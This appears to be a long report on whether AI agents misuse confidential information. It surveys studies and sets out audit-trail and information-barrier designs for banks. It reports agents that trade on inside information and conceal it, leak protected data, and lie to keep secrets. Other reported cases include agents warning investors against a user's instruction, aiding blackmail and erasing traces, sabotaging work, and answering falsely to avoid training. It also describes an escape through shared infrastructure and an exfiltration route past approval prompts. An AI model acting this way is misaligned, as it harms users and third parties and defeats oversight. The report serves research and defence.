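Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honest behaviour, such as admitting to an earlier lie. None of the examples involved trading. The share of runs with an insider trade fell from 35% to 24% for single agents and from 68% to 37% for teams. Sustained concealment fell from 31% to 16% for single agents and from 62% to 30% for teams.

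A second stage of training reduced concealment further, to 6% and 15%. In this stage, each model writes its own answers to honesty prompts and learns to match the probabilities that a smaller model, already trained for honesty, gives to each next word. Adding more honesty examples to the first stage instead had hardly any effect in a comparison on one of the Llama models.

General honesty training reduced the trading as well as the lying, which is encouraging. But after the first stage, two-thirds of the single agents that still traded also concealed it (16 out of 24 percentage points), as did about four-fifths of the teams, so the remaining cases were not much easier to find by asking the agents.

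The training also worked far better when combined with a clear rule. When the firm was threatened with closure, fully trained teams with ethical instructions traded in 6% of runs, down from 91%. Teams with the same training but any of the other three sets of instructions traded in 55% to 62% of runs.

These results don't show how the strongest current models would behave. The seven models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and the largest has 70 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), which is modest by current standards. The violation rate did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Among single agents, the larger DeepSeek model traded less often than the smaller one (14.7% against 25.9%), while the larger Gemma model traded more often than the smaller one (59.7% against 48.3%).

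### Customer data in the wrong place

Trading is a special case, because nearly every model has been trained on a great deal of text about insider trading. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a more mundane task, preparing material for a product offer. The agents did this by filling in a tool call, the structured request an agent sends to another program. They could see a fictional customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but the rules of the test barred them from including any of these details in the request.

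The researchers varied how insistently a memo from an untrusted source claimed that the details were compulsory (six levels) and how strict the agent's own instructions were (four levels). Five models from Anthropic and DeepSeek each went through all 24 combinations once, for a total of 120 sessions.

Agents put at least one protected detail into the request in 20 of 30 sessions with no visible rule, and in 18 of 30 with a general instruction to share as little data as possible. An explicit ban reduced this to 14, and a ban that expressly overrode any memo reduced it to 8. Across the three rules, agents broke the one they had been given in 40 of 90 sessions (44%, 95% interval 35–55%). When they failed, they copied an average of 3.25 of the four details.

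Neither DeepSeek model broke the strictest ban in any session, but the three Claude models broke it in 8 of 18. Six sessions per model at each level are too few to rank the models. The overall rate may also be an underestimate, because the researchers counted details only in requests that their software could read. It could read only 14 of the 24 responses from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers counted the other ten as having no leak.

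These agents broke a disclosure rule, and a search of the outgoing requests would catch them. Dong and colleagues also made one of the few direct attempts to test a use rule.

### Did the income change the offer?

The two DeepSeek models received three versions of the same customer that differed only in income ($75,000, $175,000 or $275,000). They were instructed not to use the income. The models would fail the noninterference test if the product tier they chose (standard, premium or luxury) still varied with it.

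The tier was "standard" in all 60 calls, and no statistical test found an effect of income on any of the fields the researchers had chosen in advance. To check that the experiment could detect an influence, they also allowed the models to choose a tier according to income, and the models did so correctly in all 30 calls.

The same experiment shows that a difference between two requests is not enough evidence that an agent used a secret. Of the 60 pairs of requests that the researchers compared across different incomes, 58 differed somewhere, but so did all 120 pairs with the same income, mostly in wording. Anyone who ran an agent once with the secret and once without, and counted any difference as misuse, would therefore find misuse in nearly every case, whether or not the secret had influenced the agent.

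The negative result is reassuring, but only 40 of the calls used one of the two higher incomes. Models that upgraded such customers 7% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of upgrading none in 40 calls. The models also had nothing to gain from using the income, whereas the simulated traders could make a profitable trade.

The wording of the task may also have helped. The same two models copied protected details in 5 of 12 sessions in the first experiment, where the ban was equally explicit, but never copied the income in the second. One difference is that the second experiment gave them an approved value to report instead, "not_authorized". An agent may be less likely to put forbidden information in a field when it has an acceptable alternative.

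### Opening more files than the task needs

An agent can also acquire information that nobody meant it to have for the task. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,182 invented office tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each task needed only a limited set of records. In one, an agent needed two laboratory results for a patient. It could request just those two fields or everything, which also returned the patient's national identity number and home address.

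All ten agents in the study sometimes took data they did not need, in anywhere from 6.8% of tasks for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to take more unneeded data (a rank correlation of 0.82). GPT-5.1 was a partial exception. It had the second-highest completion rate but took unneeded data in only 20.6% of tasks, so high capability does not always come with a high rate of excessive access.

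In most of these cases, the agent broke no rule it had been given. Its standard instructions said only to use appropriate tools, and an employee with the same instructions might well open the whole file. The results with an added privacy instruction are closer to a measure of how often agents break rules. Zhang and colleagues tested five agents this way. The instruction cut excessive access by 4 to 13 percentage points, but more than half of it remained for every agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 48.2% to 36.5%.

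Labels such as "confidential" in the data did not reliably prevent leaks either. After each task, the researchers asked the agent a question designed to draw out the protected information. Five of the ten agents revealed it more often in tasks with such a label than in tasks without one, and only three revealed it clearly less often. Because the labelled and unlabelled tasks were different tasks, this does not prove that the labels caused the difference.

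Under the awareness test, every extra file an agent opens can add to the list of shares it is barred from trading, even though excessive access is not itself misuse. A company that wanted to keep that list short would have to restrict what the agent can open, because telling the agent to limit its own access achieved less than half of the reduction needed.

### Keeping a secret by giving a false reason

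Agents are meant to act on some secrets without revealing them. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates such a case in a company where four employees have their personal AI agents divide up some work. Private messages show that two of the employees, Alice and Carol, are unwilling to work with a colleague, Bob, because he has harassed them, but one of them has to. Meanwhile, another agent keeps asking everyone to justify their preferences.

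Alice's agent can break her confidence by telling the truth, invent a reason, refuse to explain, or give in. Taraz and colleagues ran this scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight models, for a total of 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Among them, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was especially well prepared for the other task, and another 66 presented a true but irrelevant consideration as the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither. Most runs ended without a workable division of tasks.

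The researchers then changed how firmly the agents' instructions protected private information:

| Instruction on confidentiality | Agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Agents that made false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | about 59% |
| General | 29% | about 76% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | about 69% |

The fall from 71% to 1% is one of the largest effects of an instruction in any of these studies. It shows that current models can keep a secret when clearly told to. But the agents became somewhat less honest as they became more discreet. Adding an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf did not help, as 30 of 100 agents made false claims with it, compared with 28 without it.

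The agents also applied the rule narrowly. Alice had admitted in the same private conversation that she was unprepared for one of the tasks, and 16% of agents revealed this even when given the strongest instruction. They seem to have regarded it as ordinary work information. The judges in the *Panuwat* appeal faced the same drafting problem, that a rule may cover less than its author intended.

Two more advanced models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made fewer false claims (in 4 and 2 of 20 cases). Opus 5 more often misled people with true statements. GPT-5.6 Sol said nothing deceptive in 11 of 20 cases, though it was more likely to reveal the secret. When the researchers gave it a convenient excuse, a meeting it could easily have moved, it presented the meeting as fixed in 8 of 10 runs.

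At a bank, secrecy and accountability can conflict. If an agent has bought Birch because of the bid and a client asks why, the agent cannot answer truthfully without leaking the merger. Instructions that stress confidentiality may make the agent more likely to cite profit margins instead. The bank could reduce the problem by giving the agent someone it is allowed to tell, such as a compliance officer. Alice's agent had no such person, because it was instructed not to hand the decision to anyone else.

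Without a clear instruction, agents may not recognize that a fact needs protecting. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Loyal Agents* that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. The disclosure was honest and helpful to the other side, but it went against the interests of the user the agent represented.

### What newer models have done

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched for misconduct by models from six leading developers in simulated scenarios. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company. In one run, it found evidence that he was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. It passed the facts to the lawyer handling the closure and later warned investors, although Marcus had told it to stop.

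Many people would sympathize with the agent, but it had access to those files to help Marcus and used them for a purpose of its own. If it had misread the accounts, it could have seriously harmed an innocent man. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to help any further and done nothing else.

Other agents misused private information because the user wanted them to. Gemini 3.1 Pro went through the files of a user's former wife to build a case for a settlement, then removed the traces. In another run, it found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member. A rule on information use has to cover both agents that act against their users' wishes and employees who ask an agent to do what they themselves are forbidden to do.

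The same researchers ran a more controlled experiment that resembles a test of noninterference. They showed models 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's instructions, and asked whether the AI had followed them. The right answer was always no. They varied only a sentence about how the answer would be used.

When told that a truthful answer would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4% of 90 calls. When told the opposite, it did so in 3.3%. Nobody had expressly forbidden the model to consider the consequences, so this was not a breach of an information-use rule, but it shows that a fact that should not matter can reverse an advanced model's decision. Defining "followed" more precisely cut the error rate to about 7%.

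Models from other companies were much less affected, with error rates between 1% and 14% in the first condition. This does not show that they are more reliable in general, because the researchers chose transcripts about surveillance and AI welfare, subjects on which Claude models tend to express strong views.

Developers' reports on new models cover broader questions. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Because that assessment concerns catastrophic harm, a bank could not use it to estimate how often the models would misuse a client's secret.

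### Is the model just continuing a story?

Shkolnikov objects to how researchers interpret experiments like the simulated trader. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and hide the fact. Its record would look deceitful, but the lie would have come from a coin flip and not have been chosen to mislead anyone.

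He argues that the same mistake is possible with a language model, though a model is more complicated than two coins. The researchers wrote the character, the pressure and the temptation, and the model continued the story. An actor can read out a misleading script without planning to deceive anyone. Models also pick their words partly at random, so a model may produce a lie even when it gave the truth a higher probability.

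He tested these ideas on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. After the simulated trade, he asked each model whether the trader had received non-public information before the announcement, and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" or "no" before it picked a word. The preference for the concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not know about the tip than when she already knew.

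This result partly counts against the story-telling explanation, since what the manager knows should not matter to a model that is only making random errors. But the effect almost disappeared when he phrased the question negatively, falling to 8 points and 1 point. He also found that telling the models explicitly to hide the source raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a goal and a reason to hide it. He concludes that no experiment so far has shown a model with a deceptive goal of its own.

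Shkolnikov is probably right that the trading experiments do not establish intent, but intent mostly does not matter for an information-use rule. If an agent buys Birch because of the bid, the people who sell to it lose the same amount of money whether the model was scheming or was completing a story about a scheming trader. The definition of noninterference does not include intent. Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behaviour can do harm without a deceptive mind behind it, and gives the example of old poker-playing computers that harmed gamblers. Taraz and colleagues make the same point about their agents' false claims.

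The objection has more force as a warning about prediction. If a model tends to act out whatever role its context suggests, its violation rate will depend heavily on what that context contains. An agent with access to a real trading desk's email would read about missed targets, anxious managers and perhaps colleagues who cut corners. Although it is reassuring that a bank would never tell its agent to be ruthless, those emails could unintentionally recreate much of the experimenters' script.

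### From test results to real offices

These studies measure how often agents misuse information when misuse is possible and tempting, because the researchers set up every trial that way. Agents in real use will face such situations less often. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a year, and in 50 of them it holds a secret that it could profitably misuse. If it misuses the secret in 10% of those cases, it will commit five violations a year, or one for every 2,000 decisions. Experiments like these can help estimate the 10%, but not how often such cases arise in real use.

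For the same reason, the 35.4% from the trading simulation isn't comparable to the estimate that insider trading precedes about 20% of mergers. Many people know about each merger, and it takes only one of them to trade for the merger to count. If 50 people knew and each decided independently, a 0.45% chance of each person trading would be enough to produce insider trading before about 20% of mergers.

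Even the rate of misuse per tempting occasion may differ outside the tests. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced misconduct and refined them against particular models, so their rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Taraz and colleagues do not claim that their rates apply outside their one scenario. On the other hand, the tests mostly count obvious violations, such as a trade that contradicts the public advice or an income copied into a form. They would miss an agent that was swayed by a secret in making a decision it could easily defend, as a professional trader might be.

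Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. They might behave better than usual, or might treat the situation as fiction in which nothing matters. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model mentions this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models did. Lynch and colleagues ran a sabotage scenario 20 times with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 12 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but the sample is too small to show an effect either way.

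Comparisons within one experiment are more likely to hold outside it than the rates are, because both sides share the same artificial setting. Explicit rules reduced misuse or disclosure in most of these studies, but no study found that they eliminated it for every model. A company that wants a figure for its own agents will have to measure it by planting invented secrets in copies of its workflows and running them many times. Twenty runs, the number Lynch and colleagues used for each model, would be too few to detect rare misuse reliably. An agent that breaks the rule 1% of the time would complete 20 runs without a violation about 82% of the time, and the company would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

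## What must an audit trail record to show that information was misused?

Except in tests with planted secrets, a company has to rely on its audit trail to tell whether an agent misused information. An audit trail is a record of who or what read, sent or did something, and when. Ordinary logs of agents' actions are often not enough to show misuse, because they list events but not how sensitive the information was or where each message came from.

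### Two agents that both follow the rules

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of an organization with two AI agents. One is allowed to read a deal room, a store of confidential documents about a merger. The other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. If information from the deal room ends up in a message to the desk, the information barrier has failed, even though each agent did only what it was allowed to do.

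Suppose the deal room holds the terms of Alder's bid for Birch. A simple log of one morning might look like this:

| Time | Agent | Action | Item | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Deal agent | Read | File 4471 | Yes |
| 09:05 | Deal agent | Read | File 2210 | Yes |
| 09:11 | Deal agent | Wrote | Note 88 | Yes |
| 09:14 | Desk agent | Read | Note 88 | Yes |
| 09:20 | Desk agent | Sent message | Channel 7 | Yes |

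The log does not record that file 4471 is the merger agreement, that file 2210 is a public report on Birch's industry, or that channel 7 goes to the trading desk. Even an investigator who knew all this could not tell whether the barrier held. It failed if the deal agent summarized the merger agreement in note 88 and the desk agent passed the summary on, but it held if note 88 summarized only the industry report, and the log has the same five lines either way.

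Janssen states the problem formally. Let $E$ be the record and $D$ the true answer to the investigator's question. The record can answer the question only if some procedure $f$ gives

$$f(E) = D$$

in every case the question covers. Here $E$ is identical in the two cases, while $D$ is "failed" in one and "held" in the other, so no procedure can be right about both. A cleverer investigator would not help, and neither would more lines of the same kind.

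Many firms keep more than this, including the text of messages. If the desk agent wrote that Alder was about to bid $50 for Birch, anyone reading the message could see the breach. But the text is enough only in obvious cases like this one. A message saying that Birch looks cheap given its profit margins could have been based on either file.

### Adding the type and the link

Janssen argues that a record must meet two requirements to show that information was misused. It must sort events into the categories that the legal rule uses, such as material non-public information (MNPI) or a recipient who may not receive it, and it must include the relation that whether the rule was broken depends on. For an information barrier, that relation is derivation, meaning which earlier information a message came from. A record of derivation is a form of provenance.

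With both added, the log for the morning of the breach would look like this:

| Event | Type | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deal agent read file 4471 | MNPI about Birch | |
| 2. Deal agent read file 2210 | Public | |
| 3. Deal agent wrote note 88 | MNPI about Birch | Event 1 |
| 4. Desk agent read note 88 | MNPI about Birch | Event 3 |
| 5. Desk agent sent message to channel 7 | Recipient barred from MNPI about Birch | Event 4 |

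An investigator can now trace the message from event 5 back through events 4, 3 and 1, and conclude that the barrier failed. On the innocent morning, the entry for note 88 would be "Public" and "Event 2", and the same search would end at the industry report.

The investigator needs both the types and the links. Without the types, the investigator would know that the message came from file 4471 but not that the file was confidential. Without the links, the investigator would know only that one agent read a secret and another wrote to the traders, which is grounds for suspicion but not a finding. Janssen applies the same reasoning to whether protected data left a company's systems, whether a person could have stopped an action, and whether an agent's authority was still valid when the agent used it.

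For each question, Janssen shows that a bare log lacks something the answer depends on. This argument is convincing but comes close to being true by definition, and Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if companies' existing records already contained the types and links. A planned experiment would test the criterion by giving the same cases to three panels of experts in fields such as auditing and data protection. One panel would see only an action log, another would also see the links, and the third would see links and types. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on a link, the criterion would be false or trivial. Recruitment had not begun as of the July 2026 version of the report.

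Even a good result would not solve the harder problem of how a company can fill in the links, because the third panel would receive records that already contain them.

### Who fills in the links?

Software can record that both files were in the deal agent's context when it wrote note 88, but not easily which of them the agent drew on. An automatic entry for note 88 would therefore read "Events 1 and 2" on both mornings, and the investigator would again be unable to tell which file the agent had used.

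*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, sorts such links by origin. The software that runs the agent can record a link as it happens, a person or another model can infer one afterwards, or the agent can declare one by citing its source. Declared links are the weakest, according to the survey, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. The simulated traders that hid their tips even when questioned are another reason to be cautious about declared links.

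A cautious bank could rely on recorded links alone and treat everything the deal agent writes after opening the merger agreement as MNPI. This rule resembles the possession standard in insider-trading law and has similar strengths and weaknesses. It is easy to apply, and if the log is complete and contains no path from the merger agreement to the desk, the bank can clear both agents. But the bank would also find misuse in the innocent morning, and before long the deal agent could write almost nothing that the desk agent was allowed to read.

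The bank could instead have a reviewer compare note 88 with the two files and judge where the note came from. That would reduce false alarms, but the log should label the resulting link as a judgment. Wang and colleagues warn against reporting a single accuracy figure for a record that mixes observed links with judgments.

Derivation also differs from use, because the traders might have bought Birch that morning even without the desk agent's message. A log of what happened cannot show what they would have done without the message, so it cannot establish noninterference. At best, the log can preserve what an investigator needs to rerun the agent without the secret.

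The log may be enough for the legal awareness test, because it can show whether a secret was in an agent's context when the agent placed an order.

### Why tamper-proofing does not help

Some logs are tamper-evident. A common method adds a code to each entry, computed from that entry and the one before it, so that changing or deleting a line later breaks the chain of codes. This would expose a bank that removed the line about note 88, but it wouldn't resolve the ambiguity in the five-line log above, which nobody has altered.

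Tamper-proofing does not detect labels that were wrong from the start. If an employee labels the merger agreement "public" when filing it, the codes will show only that the label has not changed since.

Protection against tampering still matters when the log's readers did not keep it themselves, as when a regulator investigates a bank. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence or digital signing in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed. Some of those systems may have such protection, but a buyer should not assume so.

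### Information that leaves no record

Even a log with types and links would miss some flows of information. Janssen limits the criterion to flows that pass through a point where software can record them, and lists several that may not pass through one.

An audit log can record what went into a model's context and what came out, but not how the context affected the output. An agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably show this either because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it is more text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind its answer. The log also can't capture traces of old deal files in a model's trained weights.

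An audit trail can lose track of where a summary came from. Suppose the deal agent saves a note from the merger agreement on Monday that reads "Birch: worth up to $50", and the software doesn't copy the agreement's label onto the note. When another agent loads the note on Thursday, the log records that it read an ordinary memo. A bank can largely prevent this by having the software copy labels onto every new note automatically. It has less control over an outside tool that takes in text and returns a result without recording the steps in between.

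People also carry information between systems. A banker might read the deal agent's summary on one screen and type a question about Birch to the desk agent on another. The log would show an ordinary request from an employee. The bank could record which employees had seen the summary and treat all their later requests as suspect, but then the people who work on deals couldn't use most of its agents.

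Janssen also mentions timing. If the deal agent normally publishes a daily note on every company in an industry but skips Birch while a bid is pending, readers can infer something about Birch from the missing note. No message contains the secret, so the log has no entry to label.

### What current systems record

Most systems that monitor agents keep structured logs of events in order, with details such as which tool an agent called and what the tool returned. According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, these logs often leave it unclear whether one step influenced another. Some research systems do track where data came from, but few track it in detail and also use the records for several purposes, such as blocking dangerous actions and supporting later audits. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests provenance tracking all the way from source to final action.

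The survey may have missed relevant systems because it gathered papers by following citations from 15 starting points. Of the 71 works it covers, 17 had not been peer reviewed, and these were concentrated in monitoring and information-flow tracking, the areas that matter most for an information barrier. Commercial products may also do more than published papers describe.

### What regulators ask for

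*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "high-risk" AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. The article sets out specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

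Article 12 does not require a company to label events by legal category or to record what a message came from, so something close to the five-line log could satisfy it. Janssen thinks the Act's separate requirement for human oversight is a better argument for fuller records, since overseers who cannot tell whether a barrier held can hardly show that they were able to oversee the system, but grades this reading as contestable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a different criticism, that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures in how people and AI systems divide responsibility.

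The duty is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

It may not cover the agents in Janssen's example. Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that decides whether someone gets a loan would probably count as high-risk, but one that drafts merger contracts or messages a trading desk probably would not.

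In the United States, FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists auditability among the risks of AI agents, because complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It also warns that agents may misuse sensitive data unintentionally. It suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and working out how to track agents' actions and decisions. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a follow-up post by FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, reports that firms are beginning to explore agents that execute trades and others that look for insider trading. The post says it creates no new legal requirements.

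FINRA's next annual report, published on December 7, 2026, goes further. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes its suggested safeguards, which include detailed activity logs, narrow system access and no access to trading systems. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Barring access to trading systems is sensible, but it would not have prevented the breach in Janssen's example, where the desk agent only sends messages and people do the trading.

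An older FINRA rule may put more pressure on firms to keep better records. It requires brokers to review their own trades for possible insider trading and to investigate suspicious ones promptly. A broker would struggle to complete such an investigation if its AI agents left only a list of permitted actions.

### The minimum fields

The following list draws on Janssen's criterion, FINRA's suggestions and the problems described in earlier sections. It is for a firm whose agents handle MNPI, and a firm whose agents only answer questions about public documents would need much less.

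| What to log | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Time, agent and assigned task | Which agent acted, when, and for what purpose? |
| Text read or sent, and orders placed, changed or cancelled | What did the agent see and do? |
| Label on each item: type, company, client and permitted uses | Was this MNPI, and what could the agent use it for? |
| When each label began and ended | Was the information still secret at the time? |
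| Recipient, and which side of the barrier it is on | Was the recipient allowed to have it? |
| Everything in the context at each decision, including stored notes | Which secrets could have affected the decision? |
| Source of each note, message and order, and whether software, a reviewer or the agent supplied the link | Did it come from a secret, and how good is the evidence? |
| Who authorized the agent, for what and until when, plus any human approval | Was the authority valid, and could someone have intervened? |
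| Changes to trading limits and permissions, with the reason | Did a secret reach the agent through a limit? |
| Model version, settings and tool results | Can the firm run the decision again? |

Suppose one agent both drafts the merger contract and manages a portfolio. It buys 1,000 Birch shares on Tuesday, and Alder announces its bid two weeks later. The context record shows that the agent had the merger contract in its context when it placed the order, and the label dates show that the bid was still secret. Those two records are enough to justify stopping the agent from trading and beginning an investigation. If the agent had instead cancelled a planned sale, a log of completed trades would not show it, so the list includes cancelled orders.

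The firm itself has to record the link between file and order, because the Consolidated Audit Trail covers only orders and trades.

### Cost and retention

Storing the text would probably cost little. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps a day, with 400 kilobytes of text in its context at each step. Storing all of it would take 80 megabytes a day, or 20 gigabytes over a working year of 250 days, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The firm could avoid most of that storage by keeping one copy of each document and recording which documents were in the context at each step.

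Labels and links take more work, because someone has to classify each document and keep the classification up to date. One wrong label on a merger file will spread to every note made from it. Wang and colleagues say that tracing individual words back to their sources takes the most resources, and suggest matching the level of detail to the risk. A bank might have reviewers check the sources of orders and messages that cross a barrier, and rely on automatic records for everything else.

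The AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. That is short for insider trading. Chetram Balli's alleged trades on clients' mergers stretched over about 17 months, and a firm that deleted its logs after six months would have lost most of such a pattern.

American brokers already have to keep business communications, including chat and text messages, for periods set by the SEC. It is less clear when AI outputs and agent activity become records that a firm must keep. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difficult question for regulated businesses.

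### A log full of secrets

A complete log would contain the merger agreement and every summary of it, and the same for every other deal at the bank. Anyone who could search it could learn more than any single banker knows. A badly protected log would be the same kind of failure as Virtu Financial's shared database. Engineers who use logs to fix faulty agents are an obvious risk, as are other agents that help them.

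An audit trail can leak a secret even if it leaves out the secret's text. An entry that reads "MNPI about Birch" (material nonpublic information) reveals that something is about to happen to Birch, even if the merger agreement is stored elsewhere. Replacing a secret with a code computed from it can also give the secret away. If a bid is a whole number of dollars between $41 and $60, someone who knows the method can compute all 20 codes and see which one matches.

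The bank could instead use code names in the event log, and encrypt the documents and the list of real names in a separate store. Compliance staff could trace a trade back through the log to a restricted file without learning which deal it concerned, and would unlock the names only if they found such a link. Keeping the documents separate also lets the bank delete old ones without breaking a tamper-evident log. Each time someone unlocked a document, the system would log it and the bank would bar that person from trading the shares concerned.

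## Can an information barrier be built around AI agents?

A company can build a strong barrier between AI agents because it decides exactly what text each agent receives and can erase that text afterwards. The barrier can keep a trading agent from learning about a merger, but it does much less to control an agent that has to know about the merger to do its job.

### Separate agents, files and memory

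The simplest barrier is to give each deal or client its own agent, with its own files and stored memory. In the running example, one agent drafts Alder's contract to buy Birch and another manages the share portfolio. The portfolio agent cannot open the deal files, the deal agent has no tool for placing orders, and neither can read the other's saved notes. Both can run on the same model, because a model doesn't retain text between runs unless the software around it saves the text or a developer trains the model on it.

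The bank also has to decide whose permissions an agent uses. If the agent's account can open everything, anyone who can ask the agent a question can in effect open everything too. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, recommends identifying the user and limiting the agent to the files, emails and chats that user may see. That is not quite enough for a banker who works on two deals, because her agent could carry one client's secrets into the other client's documents. It would be safer to give the agent only the files that the banker may see and the current task needs.

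A shared knowledge base can break this barrier by accident. Companies often split their documents into short passages and store them in one searchable index. When an employee asks a question, software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and puts them in the model's context. If the index covers the whole bank, a trader's question about Birch may well bring up passages from the merger file, because much of that file is about Birch. Shen describes a hypothetical case in which a sales trader asks the bank's assistant to summarize recent activity in a listed company. The assistant gives the average trading volume, then adds that the merger team expects to sign a deal the following Wednesday to sell the company.

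The bank has to filter out such passages before they reach the model. If it only tells the model to ignore them, they remain in the model's context, and agents in several of the experiments described earlier broke such instructions. Where a barrier already separates two divisions, Shen advises running a different version of the assistant for each. A single wrong file permission is then less likely to expose one side's documents to the other.

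Separate agents may still share servers and networks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with reduced safeguards, bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure. They compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A bank whose agents are good at finding software flaws would need to separate the agents' machines as well as their files.

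### Starting afresh, or forgetting

A banker can't forget a merger file at will, so banks impose a cooling-off period on people who move across an information barrier. An AI agent doesn't need one, because the bank can start a new copy that has never seen the file, or erase the file from the agent's context once the agent has finished with it.

Information is hard to sell because buyers can't tell what a document is worth without reading it, and once they have read it they no longer need to pay. To address this problem, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, simulated a market in which AI agents read passages from 725 research papers, bought the useful ones, and had the rest erased from their memory. GPT-4 bought only the best passage about 17% more often when it could read the text than when it saw only titles. For GPT-3.5,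 the gain was about 5%.

Forgetting protects the seller here because the agent can't repeat a passage it no longer has. It would not be enough to enforce a rule against using information, because the agent's decision to buy or reject a passage depends on reading it, and erasing the passage doesn't undo that decision. An agent that reads the merger file, buys Birch and then forgets the file has still traded on the bid. The bank therefore has to erase the file before the agent makes any decision that the file must not affect.

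It also has to erase every copy, including saved notes and any summary the agent wrote for its own later use. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that resetting an agent's context is secure but can lose useful work. An agent that has spent the morning analyzing the portfolio would lose that analysis along with the merger file. The bank can limit the loss by saving a copy of the context just before the agent opens the file and restoring it afterwards.

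### Labels and checks

Separation and resetting both control what an agent can see. Information-flow control instead tracks information after an agent has seen it, and blocks actions that would send it somewhere it isn't allowed to go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for agents.

Every document gets a label, which can simply be the list of people who may read it. The software makes the cautious assumption that a model drew on everything in its context. Anything the model writes may go only to people who were allowed to read everything in its context. If $R$ is the set of permitted readers, then each time the agent opens a document the software updates the set:

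$$R_{\text{context}} \leftarrow R_{\text{context}} \cap R_{\text{document}}.$$

Before each tool call that sends something out, the software checks that

$$\text{recipients} \subseteq R_{\text{context}}$$

and blocks the call if the condition fails. The model has no say in the result.

Suppose a banker on the Alder deal asks an agent for some research on Birch's industry, and then for help with the contract:

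| Step | What the agent does | Who may read what it writes next | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the banker's request | All staff | |
| 2 | Opens a report on Birch's industry | All staff | |
| 3 | Sends a note on the industry to the trading desk | All staff | Allowed |
| 4 | Opens the merger agreement | Deal team only | |
| 5 | Tries to send the desk a note on Birch's profit margins | Deal team only | Blocked |

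The software blocks step 5 regardless of the note's wording, so it would stop a careful paraphrase that a search for "Alder" or "$50" would miss. It would also stop a note based entirely on the industry report, even though the agent could have sent the same note at step 3.

To enforce a rule on use, the bank has to treat a share order as a kind of outgoing message. Its software could refuse share orders from any agent whose context contains the merger agreement, which would apply the possession standard automatically. Refusing that agent's orders for all shares, not only those of the merging companies, would also cover shadow trading.

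The check has to cover every way data can leave. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could still extract passwords through `ping`, a harmless-looking network command that ran without approval. A single tool may also read a secret and send it in one step. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) test agents with a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A check based on the context before the call would allow this, so their software works out what the label would be after the call.

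### FIDES and CaMeL

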